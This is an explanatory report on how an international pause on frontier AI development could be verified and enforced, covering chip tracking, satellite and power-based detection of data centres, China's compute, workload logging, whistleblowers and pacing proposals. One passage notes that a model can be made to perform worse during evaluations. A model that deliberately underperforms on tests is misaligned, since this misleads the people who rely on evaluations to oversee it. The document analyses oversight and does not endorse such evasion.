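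When a test screens for something rare, most of the people it flags can be false alarms. Suppose 50 of the world's 30,000 frontier AI researchers work on a secret project, and a screening test flags 80% of them but also 5% of the other researchers. It would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag about 1,500. Such a test may help inspectors decide whom to question further, but it can't justify an accusation.

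Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. They aim to make cheating much harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long, but they don't expect to make it impossible.

How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would require. According to War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which needed intrusive checks.

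Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Those who check nuclear and chemical weapons agreements earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to AMC Insights (2026). AI inspectors would have to keep revising their protocols because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work.

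### Three rules that need different evidence

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on large training runs | What each large group of chips is doing | Logs, sensors, repeated calculations | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Limit on chips held | How many chips there are and who has them | Factory records, physical counts, satellite images | Chips sold before tracking began |
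| Ban on kinds of research | What people and AI systems are working on | Interviews, code, research records | Small experiments |

A limit on chips is the simplest rule to check, because inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing. But it also restricts harmless uses. A halt on large training runs would let companies keep serving customers, but would require much closer monitoring.

A research ban needs a clear line between permitted and forbidden work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators would find it very difficult to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. It suggests that companies set aside some compute for safety work and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its rivals. Auditors would mainly have to check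 that the company had published the work.

Some proposals combine the three rules. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restricts dangerous research as well as the scale of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, reports that the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Two of the other proposals set the ban at 10^27, a thousand times higher. The draft would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take more than six years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit.

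### Finding the chips

New chips are relatively easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories for cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a data centre. If governments wanted to stop production altogether, they could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a factory had closed, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). However, tracking would also need China's cooperation, because Huawei has its own AI chips.

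Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that although Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, it had identified the data centres that housed only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with intelligence agencies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

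The clearest sign of a large AI data centre from above is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. The test was small and can't show how many undiscovered sites there are, but the result makes sense because smaller data centres use the same kinds of cooling as ordinary commercial buildings.

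Electricity records have a similar weakness. A load of 10 megawatts is obvious to a power company, but it could belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a government is hiding its sites, inspectors can't rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

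Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. If inspectors track every new chip, a hidden stock can't grow, and they need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Outsiders have studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, without any access to it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips and that its computers draw 170 megawatts.

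Epoch AI used satellite images to work out when data centre buildings opened. It judged that one was running in June 2025 because the structure was complete and coloured streaks in the image suggested that the cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 it saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers, but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. For another building, Epoch AI used a local government announcement and allowed three months to install the computers.

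Each step in estimating the number of chips from such images adds uncertainty. Epoch AI first estimates the power supply from the size and number of the cooling units. According to TechSpot, this estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI then assumes that the chips are two models from Huawei's Ascend series, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. If they were Nvidia H100s, which need about a kilowatt each, 170 megawatts would support around 170,000, twice the estimate. Epoch AI also relies on a reported figure of about 76% for how full the racks are, which can't be checked by satellite.

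Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether they were being used for training, which is the main thing to check in a halt on training. At 30% of peak speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. A data centre training a frontier model looks much the same from space as one answering customers' questions.

### How much compute China has

Estimates for China as a whole are even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips from every known source, in H100-equivalents.

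| Source | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total appears to come from adding up the four lower ends and, separately, the four upper ends. That makes it too wide if the errors are independent, since all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low, or far too high, at once. Treating the errors as independent narrows the range to roughly 2.2 to 4 million, a gap still equal to 22 sites the size of Horinger.

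A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's developers would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, which makes the agreement more impressive. But the second estimate relied on a lot of guesswork, and its author accepts that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

Estimates of chip smuggling can shift with a single news story. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors' allegations about one large smuggling plot became public.

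The total also depends on what counts as China's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's total implies about 14%. Epoch AI counts chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones, whereas ChinaTalk includes both smuggled and rented chips. A treaty that limited each country's chips would have to specify whether a rented chip counts towards the customer's country or the country where it is located.

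Official declarations would help, because inspectors can check a stated number more easily than estimate one from nothing. They could count a random sample of chips at each declared site and compare the total with sales and customs records. Comparing trade records can already reveal discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

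### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, its operator can try to show that the chips' other work leaves too little time for a banned training run. The operator logs all the work the chips do, and inspectors check samples of the log. How much of the chips' time the operator must account for depends on the limit on training runs. In a year, 10,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed perform about 10^26 operations. If the limit is 10^24 operations, a banned run would take only about 1% of that, so the operator would have to account for 99% of the chips' time. If the limit is 10^27, the site could not break it within a year.

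The next table lists several of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart describe, with their estimates of how long each would take to prepare.

| Mechanism | What it checks | Preparation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and physical counts | Where chips are | Under 1 year | Inspectors need access to the sites |
| Chips that report their location | Where chips are, remotely | 2–4 years | A government might extract the chip's secret key |
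| Slow connections between small groups of chips | That they can't easily train one large model together | Mostly existing technology | May block some permitted uses |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip | What the chip is doing | 1–3 years | Both sides must trust the device |
| Repeating part of the logged work | That the log is true | Possibly years | Needs the developer's code and a data centre both sides trust |

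Low-tech methods are the most mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Of the methods that restrict training, slowing the connections between chips needs the least new technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says this may do little to slow reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips.

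Researchers have made progress on the more technical methods since Scher and Thiergart wrote. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes a program that recognises training from a chip's use of memory and power, without reading the data. Another paper shows how to reproduce a model's answers exactly, so an inspector who repeats the calculation can require an exact match instead of accepting an approximate one, which could hide information. Both are research results that nobody has installed across a data centre owned by a hostile government. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware.

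### Weights, data and algorithms

Inspectors have little hope of finding every copy of a model's weights, because even a model as large as Kimi K2.5 fits on a portable drive. For models whose developers have not released the weights, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping all copies in a few closely watched data centres. That would require security strong enough to keep out the most capable governments, which could take many years to build.

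At a declared site, secure hardware could calculate a short fingerprint of the weights. Inspectors could then confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. Existing chips may not be secure enough for this. Inspectors would also have reason to investigate if a model performed better than the permitted compute and methods should allow. But they can't test a model they don't know about, and a developer can deliberately make a model perform worse during a test.

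Training data leaves few traces. A developer that buys examples from experts or practice tasks for reinforcement learning will have invoices and contractors, but outsiders may see nothing if it downloads public text or generates more with its own models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses rules such as capping code at 5% of a model's training data. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would first need proof of which data the developer had used, and the methods for providing that proof need more research.

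New algorithms are even harder to detect, because an important idea may be only a few lines long. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, which Scher considers effectively undetectable. Inspectors are more likely to notice an algorithm when somebody uses it at scale. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters and looking for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still discover a better algorithm, but the team could not easily use it at the largest sites.

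An AI tool could review the code and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the tool had received all the code and that nobody could manipulate its results.

Published papers are another source of evidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already study scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and AI inspectors could do the same. This would mainly catch researchers who break the rules openly. It is harder to interpret when a researcher suddenly stops publishing, because they may have joined a secret project or just a company that doesn't publish its methods.

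### People and records

Interviews and whistleblowers can expose violations that no sensor would detect, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could start using both within a year. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, though the figure could be from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Most of the methods have precedents. Chemical weapons inspectors have the right to interview staff, and every American nuclear power plant has had resident government inspectors since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

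The chance that somebody will report a secret project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each of 200 employees independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 87%. With 20 employees it is only 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and the real chance could be far lower in a country that punishes informers and their families. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives.

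Lie detectors are a poor substitute for willing witnesses. The CIA requires its staff to take lie detector tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms, as in the example of the 50 secret researchers.

Researchers usually keep notes on their ideas and results, which can support what people say. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep records of their meetings, code changes and use of compute, and that inspectors be able to obtain international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that a country may not refuse, but no country has ever requested one. A right to inspect may therefore achieve little if governments are reluctant to use it.

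AI will probably make human sources less useful. A project in which AI systems do most of the research needs fewer people, so fewer people can report it. Monitoring the work of AI systems would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could do it only at sites they know about. Scher expects that once AI can do this research well, a secret project will need only compute.

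### What happens as the threshold shrinks

Inspectors also have to find smaller sites as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, in line with the older standard estimate, the same capability will take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the capability will take 10^23 FLOP.

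The table converts those numbers into H100s that train for 100 days at 30% of peak speed. The last column compares the result with figures in Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | Power | Data centres at least that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 39,000 | 39 MW | Fewer than 1,325 |
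| After 3 years at 1.5-fold a year | 3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 11 MW | About 335 to 1,325 |
| After 3 years at 3-fold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,400 | 1.4 MW | Between 335 and 30,000 |
| After 3 years at 10-fold a year | 10^23 | 39 | 0.04 MW | More than 10,000 |

At threefold progress, the sites that matter would be too small for satellites to identify reliably. At tenfold progress, a few dozen chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to consider ordinary buildings as well as data centres. Including smaller sites would also increase false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of sites would produce at most 13 false alarms among data centres above 10 megawatts, but 100 to 300 among those above 0.1 megawatts.

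These counts are rough because they come from a 2023 study that covered all data centres, most of which have few or no AI chips, and probably missed some sites. Better chips would shrink the sites further, and a violator who could wait longer than 100 days would need fewer chips.

The 1.5-fold row shows why some proposals restrict research as well as compute. Past rates of progress come from a period when companies spent billions of dollars on experiments. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If that slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the sites that matter would still be large enough to see after three years. Even a partly enforceable research ban would therefore make compute limits last longer.

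A government could also set a low limit from the start. The ban at 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft would cover the capability in this example for about four years if progress is threefold a year, but only two if it is tenfold. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not cover it even today.

### Whether compute is the only practical thing to check

People who want to concentrate on compute can point out that it is the only input inspectors can count. Chips can't be copied like files or spread by word of mouth, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, and adds that current techniques can't reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party. Controls on compute also help when inspectors miss something, because a secret algorithm, a stolen dataset or a copy of a model's weights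 is of limited use for building a stronger model without enough chips. Checking a research ban without controlling chips would depend almost entirely on people's willingness to tell inspectors about the research.

The opposing argument is that checks on compute work best for the way developers trained models until about 2024, in a single huge run at one huge data centre. Reinforcement learning has since made smaller runs more productive, and developers can spread it over more sites. MIRI's *Summary* describes simulations in which groups of small clusters trained frontier-scale models without triggering the monitoring rules that governments have adopted or proposed. Training this way cost more than ordinary training, but not enough to deter a determined government.

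Cloud computing makes it harder to find out who is using a chip. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Epoch AI could give only a wide range even for Google DeepMind's computing power, because it could not tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Cloud companies know who their customers are, and a law could require them to report it, but they would not necessarily know what those customers were computing.

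The objections weaken a halt on training runs more than a limit on chips. Spreading a run over many sites can defeat a rule that applies to each site separately, but it doesn't change how many chips a country has. Inspectors who had tracked every new chip since an agreement began could still limit the total amount of training. They would be most likely to miss chips that nobody had declared at the start, so whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would matter most for finding those.

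Nearly all of these checks require governments to let foreign inspectors in, and the United States and China are far from agreeing to that. In September 2026, American officials proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China had not said whether it would accept. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) went further than their governments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which sets out ways for the two countries to check each other's commitments through oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. They caution that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing.

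## How a moratorium could be enforced

Inspectors may find a breach but be unable to stop it, so enforcement depends on what other governments can withhold from the violator and how long the violator would need to reach the banned capability with what it already has. Governments can refuse to sell it chips, but they can't recall released weights or make people forget published ideas. A moratorium is therefore most likely to hold back capabilities that nobody has reached yet.

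### How much time a violator needs

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have both paused AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other's main threat is to resume as well. The threat works only if:

time to detect the breach + time to respond < time the violator needs

The time a violator needs depends heavily on how many chips it has. The table assumes a forbidden capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the moratorium begins and that chips run at 30% of peak speed. The last two columns show the effect of two years of better methods.

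| Violator's H100s | At the start | After 2 years at 1.5-fold a year | After 2 years at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.6 years | 4.7 years | 14 months |
| 10,000 | 13 months | 6 months | 43 days |
| 100,000 | 39 days | 17 days | 4 days |

A government with 100,000 chips could finish the run before sanctions had any effect, so other countries would have to disable its chips or deter it from starting. But these times cover only the final run. A violator would also need experiments to learn how to reach a new capability, and at most developers those cost several times as much as final runs.

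### What other governments can withhold

Only a few companies make advanced chips, so a coalition that included their governments could cut off a violator's supply. The violator would then slowly lose computing power as its existing chips failed. This would take years, and many chips have reached China despite US controls. A faster response has to target the chips the violator already owns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those fail, use other means to disrupt the violator's project.

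Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, because a government can order a website to remove them but can't find every downloaded copy. Limits on chips don't help much either. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100s outside monitored sites, which is enough to run Kimi K2.5. A moratorium therefore can't make the best AI available to the public less capable than the best open-weight model already released.

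A moratorium could still limit what people do with the weights. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 probably used about 17 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors might catch a project that size, but they would have almost no chance of catching someone who spent a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards.

Published ideas are just as hard to withdraw, and a government can only slow the development of new ones. Researchers might lose some unwritten know-how during a long halt, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued about nuclear weapons, but papers, code and AI assistants would preserve much of it.

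Governments can restrict people's movements and forbid them to work for a violator, but some people will still accept a good enough offer. Meta's recovery suggests that a rich employer can rebuild a team within about a year. Governments could also stop companies such as Mercor from selling expert work to a violator as training data, but public text is already widely available, and a violator with a good model can generate more text.

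### Whether widespread know-how defeats a moratorium

Sceptics of a moratorium argue that too many people already know how to build advanced AI for any government to stop them. They point to how quickly outsiders caught up with GPT-2 and o1.

The sceptics are mostly right about capabilities that already exist. But going beyond the frontier is harder than catching up to it, because a developer there has no stronger model to learn from.

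Gan's model shows how much this could matter. A follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the supply of new ideas runs out as the follower closes the gap, so catching up takes longer than the leader's original lead:

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US halted. With a six-month lead, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, so u is about 3.9 and 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas. The share would be 58% with an eight-month lead and 94% with a four-month lead.

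These percentages follow from the one-year estimate, which is a judgement, so they are not independent evidence for it. If the estimate is about right, Chinese developers would slow sharply once they reached the level at which American companies had stopped.

A company may already have a stronger model that it has not released, and a thief or a departing employee could spread the know-how behind it. AI systems could also replace some of the experts a violator lacks, though the violator would need chips to run them. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If it began later, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

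### What different halts would stop

A halt on final training runs prevents developers from making larger base models, but they can still test new methods, train existing models further and buy chips. A halt on all research compute also stops tests of new methods and leaves the chips to serve customers. Researchers could still work on ideas that need little testing, and Barnett found that only very tight compute caps would dramatically slow the discovery of algorithms.

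A halt on chip purchases takes longer to work, because developers can keep training on the chips they have and can move some from serving customers to research. A ban on research is the hardest to enforce, but it is the only one of these measures aimed directly at improvements that need few chips.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has set a small example of a halt on final runs. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

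The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the model, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is probably that research doesn't stop. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company does lose six weeks' use of a better model as a research assistant. If that model would have made research 6% faster, the loss over 42 days would be about two and a half days of progress. (The 6% is only an illustration.)

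This reasoning assumes that progress is limited by research, meaning experiments and the people and AI agents who design them. Evidence from 2025 supports this, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with a smaller training run. But if the next dangerous capability requires a larger base model, the delay could set Anthropic back by up to the full six weeks. The field as a whole would lose less time, because other companies are still training.

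Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still make little difference to when somebody reaches a dangerous capability.

Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That leaves fewer people for capabilities research, so it may slow the company more than delaying pretraining does. Better security also helps prevent the theft of model weights, which nobody can recall once stolen, and a count of days of delay does not measure that benefit.

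### Proposals for pacing American developers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways the US government could slow American AI companies. It thinks the government could begin with almost no preparation.

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their frontier models. The government could require them to use all their compute to serve customers, for example. They could still prepare data for later and make existing models cheaper to run.
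2. Companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. Companies use only older models, perhaps those trained at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research. This has less effect at first than the second option but more as AI takes over the research.
4. Companies keep the risk they create below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Independent assessors with access to the companies would estimate the risk.

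The project called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but also the hardest to run well, because assessors would have to put numbers on something nobody can measure. For now, it prefers a cap on research compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

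*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. The table compares the project's estimates for this cap, the waiting periods and the delay to pretraining.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts 6 weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
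| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Rapid, AI-driven acceleration of research | About 1 year |

A waiting period delays progress more than a single late training run does because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is still limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their numbers come from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so they are not an independent check on it.

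The cap has the largest effect because it directly reduces the input the forecasters think matters most. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, and the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of that. If progress depends on the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, the company would advance at about half its former speed.

A cap also works immediately, while waiting periods matter more later. elifland and romeo (2026) would combine the two if politics allowed, as they write in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

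### An agreement that restricts compute and research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to last, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits, so a secret discovery would be hard to exploit openly.

Several models that anyone can download are already above the limit of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty would leave these models available but aims to prevent more capable successors.

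Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly because better methods would weaken the compute limit. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might have little warning of another such discovery. A fundamentally different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. Scher thinks a research ban is practical partly because few people can advance frontier AI and testing most ideas takes compute.

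The plan leaves existing chips in use, so a violator could resume banned AI development quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it would be easier to accept and would preserve today's uses of AI.

### What builds up during a halt

If developers keep buying chips during a halt, they can advance faster when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out by how much. If research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, and all times are in years from the start of the project:

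2^(finish with a pause) = 2^(finish without one) + 2^(end of pause) − 2^(start of pause)

Suppose a project would take 18 months and the developer pauses after 12. The last six months of work would take 3.3 months after a one-year pause, 1.7 months after a two-year pause and about a week after a five-year pause. The pause still delays the result, but society has less time to react to the final steps, which may be the most dangerous.

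Ideas can also build up during a halt. The next table shows how much effective compute might increase if final runs stop for two years, with or without other limits. It assumes that the stock of chips grows fourfold a year unless governments stop purchases, and that methods improve threefold a year, or 1.5-fold under a research ban.

| What governments halt | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Possible jump at the end |
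|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 16-fold | 9-fold | 144-fold |
| Final runs and research | 16-fold | 2.3-fold | 36-fold |
| Final runs and chip purchases | None | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| All three | None | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |

If only final runs were halted, the full two years of growth would still accumulate. The jump when the halt ended would probably be smaller than 144-fold, because developers would not have tested their new methods in large runs, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 suggests that even a tenfold increase in scale causes many unexpected failures. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training.

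Limits on chip purchases reduce the jump most in this example, and a research ban reduces it further. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that stopping chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades even without other restrictions, because the necessary hardware might not exist yet. That argument was stronger in July 2025, before developers bought another year's worth of chips. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) recommends that individual companies delay using new models for research rather than delay training them, because delaying training would let untested ideas pile up.

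A growing stock of chips also makes an agreement less stable over time. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. As this time shrinks, both sides need more monitoring, and by month 19 the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the AI Futures Project's plan for the US and China includes a five-year pause, which would be difficult to sustain if both countries kept adding chips at this rate.

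### Objections

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues think that if the US halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think even a joint halt with China would last only a couple of years unless other countries joined or the coalition stopped them. They accept that the political will does not exist yet and suggest starting with measures to build trust.

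Supporters of a slowdown reply that it need not begin with a treaty. Parrack argues that the US has enough of a lead to slow down because it has nine times China's compute. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who argues that if one laboratory decides to stop, the others can stop more easily. Lifland wants the US to pause first and then negotiate. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. All of this assumes that the US would notice in time that its lead was disappearing.

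The objection about liberty is harder to answer. Enforcing the draft treaty would mean tracking researchers, restricting what they study and moving most AI chips into monitored buildings, and a government could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being close, and the safeguards would work only as well as the governments running them. Leaving research free could also lead to a different kind of intrusion, because better methods could eventually make home computers powerful enough to need monitoring.

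A halt would also delay benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars, so the loss would depend on how many cures require more capable general models. If most do, a halt of several decades would lead to many deaths that those cures could have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept such losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

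*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably frighten investors away for a long time. At least for chips, this concern conflicts with the fear of a sudden jump after a halt, because few new chips would accumulate during the halt if investors left.
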